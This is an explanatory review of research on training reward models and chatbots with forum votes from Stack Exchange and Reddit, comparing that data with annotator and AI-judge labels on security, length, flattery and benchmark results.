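Security is a good test because experts can check whether code is safe. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) compared secure and insecure answers on Stack Overflow. The insecure answers averaged higher scores and more comments, favourites and views. Many users apparently upvoted them because the code was simple and got rid of connection errors. An answerer's reputation was also an unreliable guide, since 71 of the 208 answers by highly reputed "trusted users" (34%) were insecure.

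However, the insecure answers also tended to be older, so some of their lead may come from having more time to collect votes rather than from readers' approval.

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) found the opposite pattern in a different sample, Stack Overflow answers whose code turned up in Android apps. The insecure answers in that sample had low scores. So voters don't always favour insecure code, but developers copy it even from answers with low scores.

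An answer can also become wrong after people have voted on it. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that only 20.5% of the obsolete answers it identified were ever updated. A voter who later notices the problem often can't withdraw an upvote, because Stack Exchange locks votes. But 58.4% of the obsolete answers were probably out of date when posted, so any upvotes they received went to advice that was already obsolete.

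Burghardt and colleagues found that acceptance itself attracts votes, so the accepted answer isn't an independent check on them, even though the asker has often tried it. Counting how often the accepted answer also has the top score would overstate how often askers and voters agreed independently. Research reviewed in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) found that scores, reputation and the acceptance mark have all misled users into trusting insecure advice.

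Votes still contain information about correctness. In the WorldPM experiments, Wang and colleagues tested reward models on replies with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs picked the correct reply 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

As the training data grew to 15 million pairs, a 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on all the tests of this kind. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't generalise to any of them. Large models can evidently learn something from votes about correctness that small models miss.

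### What the community's name adds

Whether readers like a reply also depends on where it appears. The subreddit AskHistorians requires detailed answers with sources, while the subreddit History does not. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do better when given the identity of the community that voted.

They built 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, using the later-reply rule, a minimum score ratio of 2 and at most five pairs per thread. They trained one set of reward models with the subreddit's name in front of each question and another without it. They also trained chatbots both ways with DPO, and asked GPT-4 which of two replies would get more upvotes in the given subreddit. Finally, they tested the chatbots with the name of a random subreddit instead of the right one.

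| Subject | Reward model accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name | Win rate with the name against no name | Win rate with a random name against the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

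Including the community's name raised the reward models' accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. One reason may be that the question often reveals the community. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post. The name helped the chatbot less on posts where the classifier was more confident of the right subreddit.

Human raters also favoured the chatbot that was given the subreddit's name, by 46.5% to 37.1%; the rest were ties. The raters were Reddit users who resembled each subreddit's members, though only 58% used that subreddit even occasionally. The margin was widest in the subreddit Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results in the history subreddits were mixed. Some of the overall lead may reflect fluency rather than taste, because raters flagged 14.2% of this chatbot's replies as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8% of the other's.

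These results could mean that communities legitimately want different things, or that the label is incomplete without its context, because people voted on a reply in a particular place and the dataset recorded only the question and the reply. The context matters under either reading. Suppose 80% of readers in one subreddit prefer reply A to reply B, but only 30% do in another subreddit of the same size. A reward model trained without the subreddit names learns the pooled preference of 55%, which is a reward gap of 0.20 in favour of A. If the names are included, it can learn a gap of 1.39 in favour of A for the first subreddit and 0.85 in favour of B for the second.

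Without the names, a method that flips or drops suspect labels could also remove one community's sincere votes.

The two readings differ in what a developer should do after training. If both tastes are legitimate, the chatbot should adapt to whoever is using it. If the developer wants well-sourced history, they can train on votes from both subreddits, labeled by subreddit, and then always ask for the answer AskHistorians would prefer. In both cases someone has to choose whose standard applies, because it can't be inferred from the votes. Kumar and colleagues warn that adapting to each community could reinforce its stereotypes and exclude members who disagree.

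### How a mild taste becomes a strong one

A reward model can turn a weak preference among voters into a near-certain choice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined this for five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Its reward models were trained on purpose-made and AI-generated comparisons rather than forum votes, but the kind of training was the same.

For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite a reply to add more of it while changing as little else as possible. They then compared which version people preferred with which version reward models scored higher. Averaged over the features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement was lowest for list formatting, at about 15%, because people liked lists too.

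In a sample of the training data, when only one reply in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose that reply 54.4% of the time. If the replies differed in no other way, a Bradley-Terry model would learn a bonus for jargon of $\log(0.544/0.456)$, or about 0.18. The model would then correctly predict that people choose the reply with jargon about 54% of the time. But a developer who used the model to pick the better of two otherwise equal replies would get the one with jargon every time.

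Forum votes could have the same effect through any feature that voters mildly like. Wang and colleagues found that an answer's length correlated only weakly with its upvotes in Stack Exchange data. Yet their reward models' choices depended on length more than the voters' did, especially when the models were small or early in training. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) also found that length helped predict the labels in SHP, in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*.

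Counterexamples can reduce the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added training pairs in which the losing reply contained one of the unwanted features. This cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. The original models had favored these two features no more than people did, so the extra pairs overcorrected them.

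### Votes against annotators and AI judges

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made one of the broadest comparisons. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO on 14 preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows some of the datasets and three of the categories:

| Training pairs | Who judged | Number of pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
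|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Forum voters | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Forum voters | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Visitors comparing chatbots | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Annotators | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
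| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, scoring several qualities | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

Training on forum votes made the chatbot more truthful but worse at coding, so its average score barely improved. Training on HelpSteer worked about as well as training on Stack Exchange, with one fifty-fourth as many pairs. When Ivison and colleagues cut the Stack Exchange set to the size of UltraFeedback, the chatbot's average fell to 56.7, just below the starting model's.

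They also trained a reward model on the smaller set, then used its scores to train a chatbot on its own replies. The Stack Exchange average rose to 57.3 and the drop in coding disappeared, but the UltraFeedback average also rose, to 62.2.

Some of UltraFeedback's lead may come from a shared judge, because GPT-4 both labelled the dataset and judged two of the three instruction-following benchmarks. But UltraFeedback also beat both forum datasets on reasoning and coding, where the tests mostly check answers automatically, so the shared judge can't explain the whole lead.

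Results from 2025 were kinder to Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues compared their single-website reward models with ArmoRM, an open reward model. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), ArmoRM learned from a mixture of eight sources. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the model picked the preferred or correct reply:

| Benchmark | What decides the right choice | Stack Exchange | Reddit | ArmoRM |
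|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 62.8% | 55.1% | 60.2% |
| PPE, objective questions | Checked answers | 62.1% | 59.4% | 64.3% |
| RMB | GPT-4, with human checks | 76.7% | 59.5% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench | Varies by task | 84.4% | 77.0% | 89.8% |
| RM-Bench | Mostly checked answers or planted errors | 72.5% | 60.7% | 75.4% |
| Average | | 71.7% | 62.3% | 72.4% |

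The model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored within a point of ArmoRM on average, and did better on the two benchmarks based mainly on preferences. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the two models started from different language models and ArmoRM's training mixture may have included some forum votes. Without a later-reply rule, Reddit's low scores could be due as much to unequal exposure as to Redditors' tastes.

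In a smaller comparison, Go and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs each from SHP and Anthropic's data, then used each model to pick the best of 16 chatbot replies. An AI judge preferred the pick to a random reply 56.4% of the time with SHP and 58.8% with Anthropic's data. The difference is well within the margin of error, and each model was tested on prompts from its own dataset, so the result doesn't clearly show which source is better.

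### Why votes often lose

Forum votes could do worse than other preference data because their labels are noisy, because people wrote all the replies, or because voters want something other than what the tests measure.

When Ivison and colleagues went from 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs to 500,000, truthfulness rose by 11 points, but coding, reasoning and instruction following all got worse. More pairs should help in most areas if random noise is the main problem, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Systematic errors such as unequal exposure could contribute, because more data doesn't remove them.

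Some evidence suggests that human-written replies are a handicap for reward models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* notes that people wrote all the replies in SHP, while models wrote those in Anthropic's comparisons. A reward model trained on SHP therefore gets no training on model-written text, which it will later have to score.

One experiment by Go and colleagues is relevant here and doesn't depend on voters' accuracy. They replaced the original labels in both datasets with ones from a reference reward model and treated the new labels as correct by definition. They then trained new models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 256 chatbot replies. As the number of candidates grew, a good model's scores should have risen with the reference model's. The rank correlation was 0.67 for Anthropic's data but only 0.06 for SHP.

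Voting errors can't explain that gap, because the new labels contained none. The human-written text is a plausible cause, though the two datasets also had different questions and different reference models. Some models have avoided this handicap. One that first rated each reply for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, then learned only how to weight the ratings, reached 0.98 on SHP. Wang and colleagues' Stack Exchange models also learned only from human-written answers, but did well on benchmarks full of machine-written ones.

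Ivison and colleagues argue that the choice of preferred reply matters more than the quality of the text. They split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the replies, and trained on 10,000 pairs from each group. The average scores were 57.3 for strong models, 58.1 for middling ones and 57.5 for weak ones. But models wrote all the replies, so the experiment doesn't test whether human-written text makes results worse.

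The Chatbot Arena results show how much voters' wishes can matter. Arena's votes involve neither unequal exposure nor human-written text, yet training on the 2024 set lowered the chatbot's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that voters generally preferred more toxic replies.

Forum voters' tastes also differ from those of other judges. As Wang and colleagues trained their models on more votes, the models got better at spotting errors and irrelevant replies, but not at predicting the preferences of Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. Still, outsiders share some of the voters' tastes, since in both the DialogRPT and LitBench studies crowdworkers agreed with vote-trained models more often than chance.

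Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests define a good reply. Wang and colleagues had their models choose among 256 chatbot replies, and the chosen replies got shorter as the models trained on more votes. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, performance kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the instructions ask only for the best reply and longer replies tend to score higher, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

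A cleaner comparison would change only who judges the replies. Driss and colleagues did this for Arena by having Gemini 3 Flash, an AI model, relabel the pairs people had voted on. With data weighting, a mixture of human and AI labels beat either source alone, so each kind of label contained something useful that the other lacked. Relabelling SHP in the same way would help show how much of its disadvantage comes from the votes and how much from the text.

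### What votes offer that other labels don't

People on forums ask questions because they need answers, and on specialist forums some of the voters are experts who vote for free. Hired raters often lack that expertise. Kumar and colleagues left science out of their human evaluation because the task needed specialist knowledge and they expected unreliable judgments.

Forums also provide far more pairs than anyone could afford to commission. Wang and colleagues got about 15 million from Stack Exchange, even though most questions there have only one answer and so yield no pairs. By comparison, HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs.

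Developers don't have to choose between the two kinds of label. Like Askell and colleagues before them, Wang and colleagues used votes as a first stage of training and purpose-made comparisons as a second. The table shows the average accuracy of their 72-billion-parameter reward model on eight sets of questions with checkable answers, after adjusting for length and formatting:

| Data for the second stage | Number of pairs | Without votes first | With votes first |
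|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| RLHFlow, a mixture of datasets | 800,000 | 78.1% | 79.0% |

Votes helped most when purpose-made labels were scarce. The gain in the last row may also be small because RLHFlow already contains forum votes. According to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), 93,301 of RLHFlow's pairs, about 12%, come from SHP.

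Adding the vote stage before training on HelpSteer2 also raised accuracy from 83.1% to 89.8% on a test where the wrong reply reads well but contains errors or misses the question. These comparisons don't prove that the votes themselves caused the gains, because the models without the vote stage also weren't trained on its 15 million pairs of mostly technical text. Training on the same text with shuffled labels would separate the two effects.
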